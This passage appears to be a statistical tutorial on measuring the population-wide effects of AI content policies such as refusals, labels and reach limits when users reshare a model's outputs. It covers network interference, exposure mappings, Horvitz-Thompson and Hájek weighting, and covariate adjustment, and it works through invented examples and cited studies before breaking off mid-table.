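# Estimating the population effect of AI content policies when users reshare a model's outputs: exposure mapping, adjustment and their assumptions

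## What a safety change does when users reshare a model's outputs

Many social platforms now include a generative AI model. A user can ask it for a picture, a video or some text, then post the result for others to see. Here, "assistant" means the platform's deployed model, and "reshare" means any act that passes an existing post on to other users, such as a repost or a forwarded link.

Suppose a platform changes its assistant to refuse a class of harmful requests, such as requests for fake intimate pictures of real people. The platform wants to know how much less of this material its users will see once the change applies to everyone. Those users include people who never use the assistant and see its outputs only because someone else posted or reshared them. Platforms usually estimate this with a randomized test, which gives the change to some users, withholds it from the rest, and compares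 the two groups. When people reshare outputs, this comparison can be badly wrong, and a larger sample does not fix it.

Some old figures give a rough idea of how far AI content travels from the people who make it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Facebook users saw the company's "AI info" label over 380 billion times between 1 and 29 October 2024, on a little over 360 million pieces of content, or about 1,000 views per piece. Instagram users saw it over a trillion times on some 330 million pieces, or about 3,000 views per piece. The counts don't separate reshares from recommendations and ordinary views by followers, and they include content from other companies' AI tools, so we can't use them to work out how much resharing adds. But clearly far more people only look at AI images than make them.

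### Refusals, labels and reach limits

A refusal stops the assistant from producing an output. A label leaves the output on the platform and shows viewers that AI made it. A reach limit also leaves the output up, but the platform shows it to fewer people.

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Seventeen of the 40 had their own AI tools, and 14 described controls on what those tools produce or how the results spread. Eighteen had rules about disclosing or labelling AI content. Fewer had rules that specifically limited its reach. Medium, a site for long-form writing, allowed fully AI-generated articles but excluded them from its algorithmic promotion. These are stated policies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that what platforms do can differ from what they publish.

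Meta has since adopted a reach limit on a much larger scale. On 2 December 2026 it announced that Instagram and Facebook would restrict realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that the creator has not labelled, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The rule covers content that a viewer could reasonably mistake for a real picture or recording. It exempts cartoons, other obviously stylized work and posts with minimal AI edits. When Meta detects a post that lacks a required label, it can remove the post from Instagram's Explore section, Reels suggestions and Feed recommendations, which may leave only the account's existing followers to see it, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether.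 Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label, which does not itself reduce reach, or by winning a review.

Instagram acknowledges that its automated detection misses some AI posts (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). It also expects false positives, saying that its systems "may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Anyone who estimates the effect of such a policy faces the same problem, because counting the harmful or unlabelled posts that users see also requires a detector.

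Meta's rule applies to posts, whereas a refusal applies to requests to one assistant. Followers still see a restricted post and can presumably send it to their friends. If so, the rule shrinks the audience at the start of a chain of reshares but does not restrict later reshares.

### The quantity the platform wants

Statisticians describe such problems with potential outcomes. For users numbered 1 to *n*, let $z_i = 1$ if user *i* has the policy and $z_i = 0$ otherwise, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of all assignments. The potential outcome $y_i(\mathbf{z})$ is what would happen to user *i* under those assignments, which here means the number of harmful outputs the user would see in a week. The platform can observe outcomes under only one list of assignments at a time, so most potential outcomes are unobserved.

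The standard analysis of an experiment assumes that user *i*'s outcome depends only on that user's own treatment, $z_i$, so each user has just two potential outcomes, one with the policy and one without. This is called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It fails when one user's outcome depends on which other users got the treatment, which is called interference or spillover. Resharing produces interference almost by definition, because what users see depends on what their friends could make with the model.

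With interference, each user could have a different potential outcome for every possible list of assignments, and thirty users allow $2^{30}$ lists, a little over a billion. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, start from this general case and note that if interference were completely arbitrary, an experiment could not produce meaningful averages for particular kinds of exposure. Researchers therefore have to assume something about who affects whom, and much of the disagreement later on is about which assumption to make.

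Out of all these lists, the platform's question concerns only two: everybody has the policy, or nobody does. The global treatment effect is the average difference between them,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i(\text{all treated}) - y_i(\text{none treated})\,\big].$$

Many papers call it the global average treatment effect, or GATE. A split test can't measure either term directly, because only some of its users have the policy.

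A split test readily gives the difference in means, which is the average outcome of the treated users minus the average outcome of the control users, with no correction for interference. *Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026), like many other papers, warns against reading this difference as the global effect. It concludes that standard estimators are biased because, when a coin flip decides each person's assignment, friends end up in different groups and influence each other. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, cite experiments in which the bias was comparable in size to the treatment effect.

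### Treating the person who prompts, the person who views, or the item

"Treated" can mean quite different things depending on the policy, and it pays to settle this before choosing an estimator.

A test of refusals naturally assigns treatment to the user who prompts. The assistant refuses harmful requests from treated users and answers control users as before. But the harm occurs among the people who see the reshared outputs. Cheng and colleagues face the same mismatch in studying features that make sharing easier, because the treatment changes the sender's behaviour while the views they want to count occur among the receivers.

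A platform can also assign the treatment by viewer. It could show AI labels to a random half of its users and hide them from the other half, even on the same post. This helps because the treatment and at least part of the outcome then belong to the same person. Interference remains, though, because a viewer who notices the label may decide not to reshare the post, which makes that viewer's friends less likely to see it, whether or not they are shown labels.

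Reach limits are most naturally applied to individual posts. The platform restricts a random sample of posts and leaves comparable posts alone. But the platform cares about the effect on users, and each user sees a mixture of restricted and unrestricted posts, so there is no clean group of treated users to compare with untreated ones. Statisticians call this a bipartite design, one in which the units that get the treatment and the units whose outcomes are measured are separate populations.

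An experiment can also treat the links between users, an approach that Kuriksha and Hung (2026) develop at Meta in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*. Their examples include a change to the algorithm that governs what friends see from each other. If one friend is in the test group and the other in the control group, the link between them can carry only one version, so at least one of them gets a mixed experience. Kuriksha and Hung let each user's own assignment decide most of that user's links and settle conflicts by a fixed or random rule. When every user takes part in the experiment, the share of links that carry the new version differs by only 50 percentage points between treated and control users. If outcomes are linear in that share, the raw difference in outcomes is half the global effect, and doubling it gives the full effect. The method assumes that users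 respond only to the treatment of their own links, so it misses any effect that reaches a user because a friend's own experience changed.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, each user of a platform sees 8 harmful outputs a week, 2 from their own prompts and 6 that friends reshare. Under a new refusal policy, a treated user's prompts produce half as many harmful outputs, so half as many from those prompts circulate. Nothing else changes. In particular, users don't switch to another model, and those who still get harmful outputs reshare them at the same rate as before.

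If everyone has the policy, each user sees 1 output from their own prompts and 3 from friends, 4 in all. The global treatment effect is 4 − 8 = −4.

Now the platform runs a test that randomly assigns the policy to half the users. Of the 6 outputs that used to reach a user through friends, the 3 made by control users still arrive, while the 3 made by treated users fall to 1.5. Treated and control users therefore both receive 4.5 on average, because the refusal policy limits only what a user can make, not what friends send them.

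| Situation | Own prompts | Friends' reshares | Total seen per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the policy | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Everybody has the policy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Test: treated user | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Test: control user | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The difference in means is 5.5 − 6.5 = −1, a quarter of the true effect of 4 − 8 = −4. Control users see 6.5 outputs, rather than the 8 they would see if no one were treated, because some of their friends are treated. Treated users see 5.5, rather than the 4 they would see under full rollout, because they still receive material from control friends. These two gaps of 1.5 add up to the difference of 3 between the estimate and the true effect.

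Changing the share of users who have the policy does not help. If 1% have it, about 5.97 outputs reach each user through friends, and the comparison is 6.97 outputs for users with the policy against 7.97 for users without it. If 90% have it, the comparison is 4.3 against 5.3. The difference is always −1 because the outputs that arrive through friends cancel out in the subtraction. In this example, the difference in means captures only the harm from users' own prompts, which account for 2 of the 8 outputs, and it misses the rest however many people take part.

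A user who never prompts the assistant sees 6 outputs a week before the change and 3 after full rollout. In the test, such users see 4.5 on average in either group, so the measured effect on them is zero.

The total effect has two parts. The direct effect is what a user's own treatment does to that user, and the indirect effect is the sum of what the neighbours' treatments do to that user. *Unbiased Treatment Effect Estimation under Network Interference via Neighborhood-Excluded Cross-Fitting* (2026) defines both alongside the global effect. In the example, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is −3. They sum to the total of −4 because the example is linear, meaning each treated source removes the same amount whatever the others do. In a real network the two may not sum to the total, for instance if a post spreads widely only after several friends have shared it.

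The gap could easily change a decision. An assistant that refuses more will also turn away some legitimate requests. If a platform weighs those refusals against an estimate of one fewer harmful output per user per week, it may well drop a policy that would have prevented four per user per week.

The estimate can be corrected by arithmetic if we know how much of what people see reaches them through others and assume that the response is linear. In the invented example, a user's own prompts account for 2 of the 8 outputs they see, so treated and control users differ by only a quarter in the share that comes from treated sources, and dividing −1 by a quarter gives −4. Kuriksha and Hung make a broadly similar correction. A real platform would have to measure the share and justify the assumption of linearity.

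### Four views of how to proceed

Researchers have gone about this in four main ways.

- Specify the exposure. The analyst writes down an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces everyone's assignments to a short label for each user, such as "treated, with all neighbours treated", and then compares outcomes across labels. Aronow and Samii set out the standard version, in which the rule has to be correct.
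- Accept an imperfect exposure. The analyst uses similar labels, concedes that they probably leave something out, and works out what the comparison still estimates.
- Separate the arms by design. The platform assigns whole groups of connected users together, so that most reshares pass between people with the same assignment. Kuriksha and Hung point to the price: the effective sample size shrinks towards the number of groups.
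- Measure propagation. The analyst uses the platform's logs of which share led to which view, and scales the estimate up to allow for further rounds of resharing. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, an estimator of this type had much less bias than the difference in means.

These views part ways over two assumptions, and the invented example shows why each matters.

One assumption is that influence stays near its source in the network. The table holds wherever the 6 reshared outputs come from, because a coin flip treats half of all sources. A correction, however, depends on how far the outputs have travelled. If friends made those outputs themselves, the analyst needs to know only which friends had the policy. If the outputs passed through five or six people on the way, the analyst can learn little about them from the friends' assignments, and a label built from direct neighbours would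 miss most of the effect. Measuring propagation allows for long chains but requires assumptions about how quickly they die out.

The other condition, sparse dependence, is that few users' outcomes depend on one another. Suppose all 6 reshared outputs come from a single account that everybody follows. Nobody then sees the average of 4.5. If the coin flip puts that account in the control group, treated users see 7 outputs and control users see 8. If the account gets the policy, treated users see 4 and control users see 5. The difference in means is −1 in both cases, but everything the platform could learn about the other −3 depends on that one coin flip, even with a hundred million users in the test.

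## The first view: specify each user's exposure and weight by its probability

When coin flips decide who gets the refusal policy, some users by chance get it along with all of their friends. If their friends made all the reshared outputs they see, these users see 4 harmful outputs a week, as in the invented example after a full rollout. Other users have neither the policy nor any friends with it, and they see 8. The first view compares these two groups and leaves out everyone else.

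Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because a user with two friends is far more likely to be in either group than a user with twenty. The analyst therefore divides each user's outcome by the probability that the user would be in their group. The platform can calculate that probability because it ran the randomization.

This view is attractive because it does not require a model of how people respond to harmful outputs, and it allows users to differ from each other in any way. If the analyst has correctly described whose treatment affects whom, randomization alone makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it equals the true effect on average over all the assignments the experiment could have produced.

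### From vaccine groups to exposure mappings

Aronow and Samii built their method on work by Hudgens and Halloran (2008), who assumed that people belong to separate groups and that interference happens only within groups. Statisticians call this partial interference. This assumption suits vaccine studies, because vaccines can protect the neighbours of the people who receive them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that randomize twice, first across groups and then across the individuals in each group, so the experimenter can see how unvaccinated people fare when many or few of those around them are vaccinated. Users of a social platform rarely fall into groups that don't affect each other, so the method needed a more general way to specify who affects whom.

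Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, used an assumption that he called constant treatment response. Under this assumption, many different lists of assignments can amount to the same "effective treatment" for one person, who then has the same outcome under all of them. Cases between no interference and completely arbitrary interference include those where only a reference group matters, or only the number of treated people, regardless of who they are.

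Aronow and Samii combined this idea with the known probabilities of a randomized experiment. Their exposure mapping is a function $f(\mathbf{z}, \theta_i)$ that takes the full list of assignments $\mathbf{z}$ and some traits $\theta_i$ of user *i*, and returns a label for that user. In their applications, $\theta_i$ records who user *i*'s friends are, but it could also cover friends of friends or differences in age. One of their mappings has four labels, based on whether the user is treated and whether at least one of the user's friends is treated.

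The mapping is correctly specified if the label captures everything about the assignments that matters to the user. Formally, for every user *i* and any two lists $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ that the experiment could produce,

$$f(\mathbf{z},\theta_i)=f(\mathbf{z}',\theta_i)\ \Rightarrow\ y_i(\mathbf{z})=y_i(\mathbf{z}').$$

This condition is demanding. The label "at least one treated friend" would be wrong for the refusal policy, because a user whose fifty friends all have the policy receives much less harmful material than a user with one such friend among fifty. "All friends treated" is better, but it is also wrong if friends pass on outputs that strangers made. The section on the second view covers what the comparison estimates when the mapping is wrong. The rest of this section assumes neighbourhood interference, meaning that only a user's own treatment and those of direct friends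 affect that user's outcome.

### Exposure probabilities

The exposure probability $\pi_i(d)$ is the chance that user *i* ends up with label *d*. In principle the analyst lists every assignment that the experiment could produce, finds the label that each one gives the user, and adds up the probabilities of the assignments that give *d*:

$$\pi_i(d)=\sum_{\mathbf{z}}\Pr(\mathbf{Z}=\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{z},\theta_i)=d\}.$$

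If independent coin flips decide who gets the policy, you can multiply the individual probabilities. For example, a user and two friends all get the policy with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

More complicated designs have too many possible assignments to list, so the analyst estimates the probabilities by rerunning the randomization thousands of times on a computer and counting how often each user gets each label. Aronow and Samii give a rule for how many runs are enough. If the rarest label has probability 0.0005 and the analyst accepts a relative bias of 0.5% from the simulation, 10,593 runs are enough. The simulation doesn't use outcomes, so a platform can check the probabilities before it starts the test.

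The method requires positivity, meaning that every user could have received each exposure being compared. If a platform leaves the accounts of news organizations out of its test, any user who follows one has no chance of being "treated, with all neighbours treated", so the experiment can't give a weighted estimate for that user. *Design-Based and Network Sampling-Based Uncertainties in Network Experiments* (2025) points out that positivity can also hold in the full network but fail in a sample of it.

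### Two ways to weight, and four users in a line

The basic estimator comes from survey sampling and carries the names of Horvitz and Thompson. To estimate the average outcome under exposure *d*, it adds up the outcomes of the users who received *d*, each divided by its probability, and divides the total by the number of users:

$$\hat\mu_{HT}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{D_i=d\}\,Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}.$$

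Here $D_i$ is the label that user *i* received and $Y_i$ is the observed outcome. User *i* enters the sum with probability $\pi_i(d)$ and, if included, has weight $1/\pi_i(d)$. The probability and the weight cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased. The effect estimate is the difference between two such averages.

Four users form a line, A–B–C–D, and each is friends only with the users next to them. Each independently gets the refusal policy with probability 1/2. A and D have one friend each, so each is "treated, with all neighbours treated" with probability 1/4. B and C have two friends each, so their probability is 1/8. The probabilities for "untreated, with no neighbours treated" are the same. As in the running example, users see 4 harmful outputs under the first exposure and 8 under the second.

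Suppose A and B get the policy and C and D don't. A is the only fully treated user and D is the only fully untreated one. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates are (4 ÷ 1/4)/4 = 4 for the treated mean and (8 ÷ 1/4)/4 = 8 for the untreated mean. Their difference is −4, which equals the true effect.

If all four users get the policy, each sees 4 outputs, but the estimated treated mean is (16 + 32 + 32 + 16)/4 = 24. The estimate is this high because the estimator gives each user a large weight to account for how rarely the exposure occurs, and here it occurred for all four at once. There are only sixteen possible assignments, so a small table can show every result.

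| Users with the policy | Chance | Treated mean | Untreated mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 0 | 48 | −48 |
| A only, or D only | 2/16 | 0 | 24 | −24 |
| B only, or C only | 2/16 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| A and B, or C and D | 2/16 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Any other pair | 4/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All but A, or all but D | 2/16 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All but B, or all but C | 2/16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 1/16 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

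The differences average exactly −4 when weighted by their probabilities, so the estimator is unbiased. But only two of the sixteen assignments give −4, and five make the policy appear to increase harm.

The Hájek estimator removes much of this instability. Instead of dividing by the number of users, it divides by the sum of the weights actually used:

$$\hat\mu_{H}(d)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{D_i=d\}\,Y_i/\pi_i(d)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{D_i=d\}/\pi_i(d)}.$$

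When all four users have the policy, the weights are 4, 8, 8 and 4, which sum to 24, so the estimate is 96/24 = 4. It is 4 whenever at least one user is fully treated, because a weighted average of identical numbers is that number. As *Rerandomization and high-dimensional adjustment with assignment-dependent auxiliary variables under network interference* (2026) explains, adding a constant to everyone's outcome doesn't change Hájek's estimate of the effect. It can change the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

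The Hájek estimator is slightly biased in finite samples because it is a ratio with a random denominator, but Aronow and Samii show that this bias tends to be small relative to the estimator's random variation. Hájek is not always the more precise of the two estimators. According to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026), it has the smaller variance when outcomes lie close to their mean and the number of sampled units varies by chance. Hájek also gives no effect estimate when either exposure group is empty. In the line of four, this happens under fourteen of the sixteen assignments, because only two make at least one person fully treated and another fully untreated. More generally, both estimators need enough observations at each exposure level, according to the review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025).

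Good predictions can also make the estimate less variable. The analyst predicts each user's outcome from data that predate the test, applies Horvitz-Thompson only to the prediction errors, and adds the average prediction back. When all four users have the policy, the error is 20 with plain Horvitz-Thompson and would be 5 if the analyst had predicted 5 outputs for every user. Aronow and Samii note that this correction keeps the estimator unbiased as long as the prediction rule doesn't use the experiment's data. Platforms have suitable data for these predictions, since they know what each user saw last month.

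### Joint exposure probabilities

A confidence interval needs more than each user's own probability, because users who share friends tend to receive the same exposure together. Let $\pi_{ij}(d)$ be the joint exposure probability, the chance that users *i* and *j* both get label *d*. The variance of the Horvitz-Thompson mean is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\Big)y_i^2+\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\frac{\pi_{ij}}{\pi_i\pi_j}-1\Big)y_i y_j\Big],$$

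where every $\pi$ and $y$ refers to exposure *d*. If two users' exposures are independent, $\pi_{ij}=\pi_i\pi_j$ and the pair drops out of the second sum.

In the line of four, A and B are both fully treated when A, B and C all get the policy, which has probability 1/8. If their exposures were independent, the probability would be 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. The exposures of A and D are independent, because A's depends only on the coin flips for A and B, and D's only on those for C and D. Adding up all the terms gives a variance of 42 for the treated mean, whereas an analyst who ignored the pairs would get 20.

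The analyst can estimate most of this variance from the data, but not all of it. No user can be fully treated and fully untreated at once, so the analyst never observes both outcomes for the same user and can't estimate how they vary together. Many pairs of users present the same problem. In the line, only A and D can have opposite exposures, so A can't be fully treated while B is fully untreated. Aronow and Samii replace the missing terms with upper bounds, which can make the estimated variance too large on average but not too small.

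They tested the procedure in 500 simulated experiments on 144 real friendship networks from American schools, which averaged 626 students. Each experiment treated a random tenth of the students in every network. The outcome was the number of after-school activities, with known effects built in. For example, having a treated friend raised an untreated student's activities by a quarter, or about 0.5 on average. The Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimators had no visible bias, and their 95% intervals covered the truth between 96% and 99% of the time. The unweighted difference between untreated students with and without a treated friend overstated the effect by 0.42, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. This is presumably because sociable students join more activities and are more likely to have a treated friend.

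The bounds overstated the uncertainty in the estimates. For students who were treated and also had a treated friend, the average estimated standard error was 0.28, while the estimates' actual standard deviation was 0.13.

### The school anti-conflict experiment

Aronow and Samii then applied the method to a real experiment that Aronow had run with Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Hana Shepherd. It tested whether a programme against bullying and other student conflict would spread from participants to their friends. The data, which Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow deposited in 2020 as *Changing Climates of Conflict*, come from 56 New Jersey schools in 2012–2013. The original article, also titled *Changing climates of conflict*, reports 24,191 students.

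The researchers randomly chose 28 of the 56 schools to host the programme. In every school they had selected 40 to 64 eligible students, not at random, and in the host schools they then randomly invited half of these students to take part. Participants met programme staff every two weeks to discuss conflicts at their school and ways to help other students. To map the network, the researchers asked students to name up to ten schoolmates they had recently chosen to spend time with, and counted two students as friends if either named the other.

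Aronow and Samii's mapping had five labels. All students in schools without the programme had the label "no exposure". The other four labels divided students in host schools by whether they took part and whether at least one friend did. Only eligible students could receive all five, so Aronow and Samii limited the analysis to 2,050 of them to satisfy positivity. The outcome was whether a student reported wearing a wristband the programme gave out as a public sign of support. The estimates below are differences from the "no exposure" group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

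| Exposure in a host school | Horvitz-Thompson | Hájek |
|---|---|---|
| Not a participant, no participating friend | 5.7 (−6.5 to 17.9) | 5.8 (−6.7 to 18.3) |
| Not a participant, participating friend | 15.4 (9.7 to 21.1) | 15.4 (8.1 to 22.7) |
| Participant, no participating friend | 30.5 (2.9 to 58.1) | 29.2 (5.1 to 53.3) |
| Participant, participating friend | 29.9 (26.0 to 33.8) | 30.7 (21.1 to 40.3) |

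Students who did not take part but had a friend who did were about 15 percentage points more likely to wear the wristband, roughly half the effect of taking part. Comparing participants with non-participants in the same schools would have had the same problem as the invented refusal test. It would have counted these students as controls and, as Aronow and Samii stress, drastically understated the programme's effect.

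Wristband wearing is a convenient outcome for the method but a weak test. The programme handed out the wristbands, so we would expect almost nobody in the "no exposure" group to wear one, and almost nobody did. Official reports of conflict are a more demanding measure, and they also fell. The original article estimated the fall at 30%, and a later *Correction* by Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow lowered the estimate to 25%.

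### Highly connected users

This method suits school networks because students have few friends. In the simulation on school networks, 82% of the students had ten or fewer, and the most popular had 39. If a fair coin assigns each user to treatment or control, a user with *d* friends is fully treated with probability $2^{-(d+1)}$, since the user and all *d* friends must be assigned to treatment. That probability is 1/2048 for 10 friends and about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for 100.

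Suppose a hundred million users take part. If each has 10 friends, about 49,000 will be fully treated, which is plenty. If each has 25 friends, the expected number is one or two, and with 100 friends there will be none. Treating more than half of the users doesn't solve the problem, because it makes full treatment more likely but full non-treatment less likely. If 90% of users have the policy, someone with 10 friends is fully treated with probability 0.31 and fully untreated with probability 10⁻¹¹.

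A better weighting scheme can't solve this problem. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, prove a lower limit on the variance of any estimator that is unbiased whatever the outcomes are, and the limit grows with the inverse of the smallest exposure probability. If even one user in a population of a hundred million has 100 friends, their formula gives a worst-case standard deviation of at least 16 million times the largest possible outcome. This user contributes nothing to the estimate in almost every run of the experiment, and an enormous amount in about one run in 10³⁰. The estimator is unbiased only because the average over all possible runs includes those rare ones.

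Karwa and colleagues conclude that the estimate converges as the population grows only if the largest number of friends any user has rises no faster than about the logarithm of the number of users. With fair-coin assignment and a hundred million users, their guarantee for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator allows each user at most roughly 13 friends, but many people on social platforms follow hundreds of accounts.

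An analyst could drop the highly connected users, but the estimate would then describe only the remaining users. Effects can differ between groups, as the school data suggest. Gao and Ding (2025), in *Causal inference in network experiments*, reanalysed the five largest host schools. Among 1,685 students with at least one eligible friend, having a participating friend raised wristband wearing by 4.8 points. Among the 150 who were eligible themselves, the increase was 16.8 points. The second figure has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a platform could not assume that users with a dozen friends respond like users with five hundred.

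### Threshold exposures

A common remedy is to loosen the label. The analyst might require that at least 80% of a user's friends have the policy, rather than all of them, and that at most 20% have it for the comparison group. A user with 10 friends then counts as treated with probability 0.027, which is 56 times the original 1/2048.

The looser label is correct only if a user with at least 80% of friends treated sees the same outputs as they would with 100% treated. In the running example, each additional treated friend removes some harmful outputs, so with 10 friends per user and the 80% threshold, the comparison gives −2.9 on average instead of −4.

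Users with 100 friends need a much looser threshold, because even the 80% label has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 60% the probability rises to 0.014, but the comparison then gives −1.7, not much better than the −1 from the plain difference in means. A threshold loose enough to give the analyst enough data therefore corrects little of the bias for the users who most need the remedy.

With the loosest threshold, "at least one treated friend", many users count as treated. But Karwa and colleagues point out that control users are as hard to find as before, because they must still have no treated friends.

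### Regression on exposure

Analysts of randomized network experiments use regression for two different purposes. The first is a convenient way to compute the Hájek estimator. If the analyst regresses outcomes on indicators for the exposure labels, with weights of $1/\pi_i$, the coefficients are exactly the Hájek means. This adds no assumption about outcomes and makes it easy to include covariates such as age or past activity.

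Most software reports standard errors that ignore the dependence between connected users. Gao and Ding simulated a network of 1,456 people in which each person's outcome depended partly on those of their friends. Nominal 95% intervals based on ordinary robust standard errors covered the truth only 66% of the time. Gao and Ding instead allow for correlation between any two people within a few steps of each other in the network. The usual formula can produce variances that are too small, or even negative, so they alter it to rule out negative values. With this change, coverage rose to 96%. In the same simulation, the Hájek estimates had a standard deviation of 0.84, against 1.38 for Horvitz-Thompson, and adjusting the Hájek estimates for a covariate reduced their standard deviation to 0.64. Gao and Ding caution that covariates don't always help when exposure probabilities differ between users.

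The weights matter because, according to *Design-Based and Network Sampling-Based Uncertainties in Network Experiments*, unweighted regression on several related exposures estimates a different effect and can have contamination bias, where the coefficient for one exposure includes part of the effect of another. The paper recommends inverse-probability weighting in such cases.

The second use of regression does change the assumptions. The analyst regresses outcomes on the user's own treatment and the share of friends who have the policy, then extends the fitted line to the two cases of interest, where the share is 0 or 1. In the running example, a user with own treatment $z_i$ and a treated share $s_i$ sees

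$$y_i = 8 - z_i - 3s_i$$

harmful outputs. Regression would find the coefficients −1 and −3, which add up to −4, the right answer. Nobody has to be fully treated, so highly connected users no longer pose an obstacle.

This works because the outcome is linear in the share. Gao and Ding show that a suitably weighted regression recovers the average slope even if each user has a different straight line. But if the relationship isn't linear, the experiment may not reveal it. Among users with 100 friends, about 96% will have between 40 and 60 treated friends, so the analyst mostly sees the middle of the range and has to extrapolate to the ends. Suppose that harmful posts keep circulating as before until 80% of a user's friends have the policy, and then fall by half. A regression on these users would find no effect from friends and estimate the total effect as −1, when it is actually −4.

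Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024) object in *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* that regressions of this kind also tend to assume that all friends count equally. That assumption describes resharing poorly if one prolific friend supplies most of what a user sees. Their estimator lets every friend have a different effect on every user, but it limits the number of friends whose treatments can interact, which they call β. With β = 1, each friend's treatment changes the user's outcome by a fixed amount, regardless of the other friends' treatments. With β = 2, pairs of friends can also have a joint effect, and so on. They give the example of a feature for chat rooms of up to five people, where β = 5 would be a natural choice.

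The new estimator is much more precise than Horvitz-Thompson. With a fair coin and β = 1, its weight on the outcome of a user with 10 friends is never more than 22, whereas the Horvitz-Thompson weight is 2,048 if that user is fully treated. When each user has the policy with a small probability *p*, the variance of Horvitz-Thompson grows like $1/(np^d)$, while that of the new estimator grows like $1/(np^\beta)$ times a polynomial in *d*. Cortez and colleagues prove that, for a small enough *p* and β well below *d*, no estimator can avoid the factor $1/p^\beta$.

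The limit on interactions may be reasonable when harmful outputs arrive from each friend separately. As Cortez and colleagues acknowledge, it fails when effects have thresholds or saturate, because the effect of giving one friend the policy then depends on how many of the others have it. A recommendation algorithm that promotes a post only after enough people have shared it could easily create such a threshold. A platform that doubts these assumptions about outcomes can instead raise the exposure probabilities by giving whole clusters of connected users the same assignment, as in the third view.

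## Without randomization: adjusting for who is exposed

In the first view, exposure probabilities come from the randomization, but many policies aren't randomized. For example, creators often decide for themselves whether to label an AI image. The analyst can still compare users with different exposures, but must estimate from data how likely each user was to have each exposure.

Suppose a platform offers creators a setting that labels all their AI images, and the company running it wants to know whether labels reduce the number of misleading AI images that people reshare. Users who switch the setting on count as treated. Users also see the labels on their friends' images, so what they reshare can depend on their friends' settings as well as their own.

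### Why similar friends confound exposure

People tend to form ties with others like them, which sociologists call homophily, so careful users tend to have careful friends. Careful users are more likely to label images, and they would reshare few misleading ones even if labels didn't exist. Users whose friends label more images will therefore reshare fewer misleading images even if the labels have no effect.

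Forastiere, Airoldi and Mealli (2016), in *Identification and estimation of treatment and interference effects in observational studies*, set out what an analyst has to assume to get around this. Let $Z_i$ be user *i*'s own treatment, $G_i$ a summary of the friends' treatments, such as the share who label, and $X_i$ the user's observed traits. The assumption is

$$Y_i(z,g)\ \perp\ (Z_i,G_i)\ \mid\ X_i .$$

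This is an ignorability (or unconfoundedness) assumption. It requires that among users with the same $X_i$, those who label and have friends who label would have behaved like the others under the same exposure. Unlike the usual version, which covers only a user's own treatment, it also covers the friends' treatments, so $X_i$ normally has to include facts about the friends, such as their number, their average age or how many are professional photographers.

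Homophily violates the assumption and causes bias when a trait missing from $X_i$ both shapes friendships and affects the outcome. Carefulness is such a trait, and platforms don't record it. According to Forastiere and colleagues, homophily is harmless if $X_i$ includes the traits that bring friends together, if those traits don't affect the outcome, or if people become friends because of the treatment itself. No one can tell from the data whether the assumption holds, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes.

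Forastiere and colleagues also work out the error that results when an analyst adjusts for enough traits but ignores the friends' treatments. If friends affect treated and untreated users equally, the estimated direct effect is off by

$$\sum_x\sum_g \delta_x(g)\,\big[\Pr(G=g\mid Z=1,x)-\Pr(G=g\mid Z=0,x)\big]\Pr(x),$$

where $\delta_x(g)$ is the effect on users with traits *x* of moving their friends from some reference exposure to *g*. The error vanishes if friends have no effect, or if a user's own treatment is unrelated to the friends' treatments. Independent coin flips ensure that the two are unrelated, which is why the difference in means in the running example equalled the direct effect of −1.

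When users choose their own policy, their choices are usually related to their friends' choices. Suppose the refusal policy in the running example were optional, and 60% of adopters' friends had adopted it, against 30% of other users' friends. Adopters would see 8 − 1 − 3 × 0.6 = 5.2 harmful outputs a week and the others 8 − 3 × 0.3 = 7.1. The difference of −1.9 equals neither the direct effect of −1 nor the global effect of −4. It depends on how strongly adopters cluster, so the same policy would give a different figure in a network with more or less clustering.

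### An example with one covariate

In this invented example, the labelling platform has 1,000 professional accounts and 1,000 hobby accounts. Professionals mostly befriend each other, label more often and reshare fewer misleading images anyway. The table gives the number of users with each exposure and how many misleading images each of them reshares in a month.

| Exposure | Professionals | Hobbyists |
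|---|---|---|
| Labels, as do most friends | 600 users, 3 images | 100 users, 7 images |
| Doesn't label, nor do most friends | 100 users, 4 images | 600 users, 10 images |
| Mixed | 300 users | 300 users |

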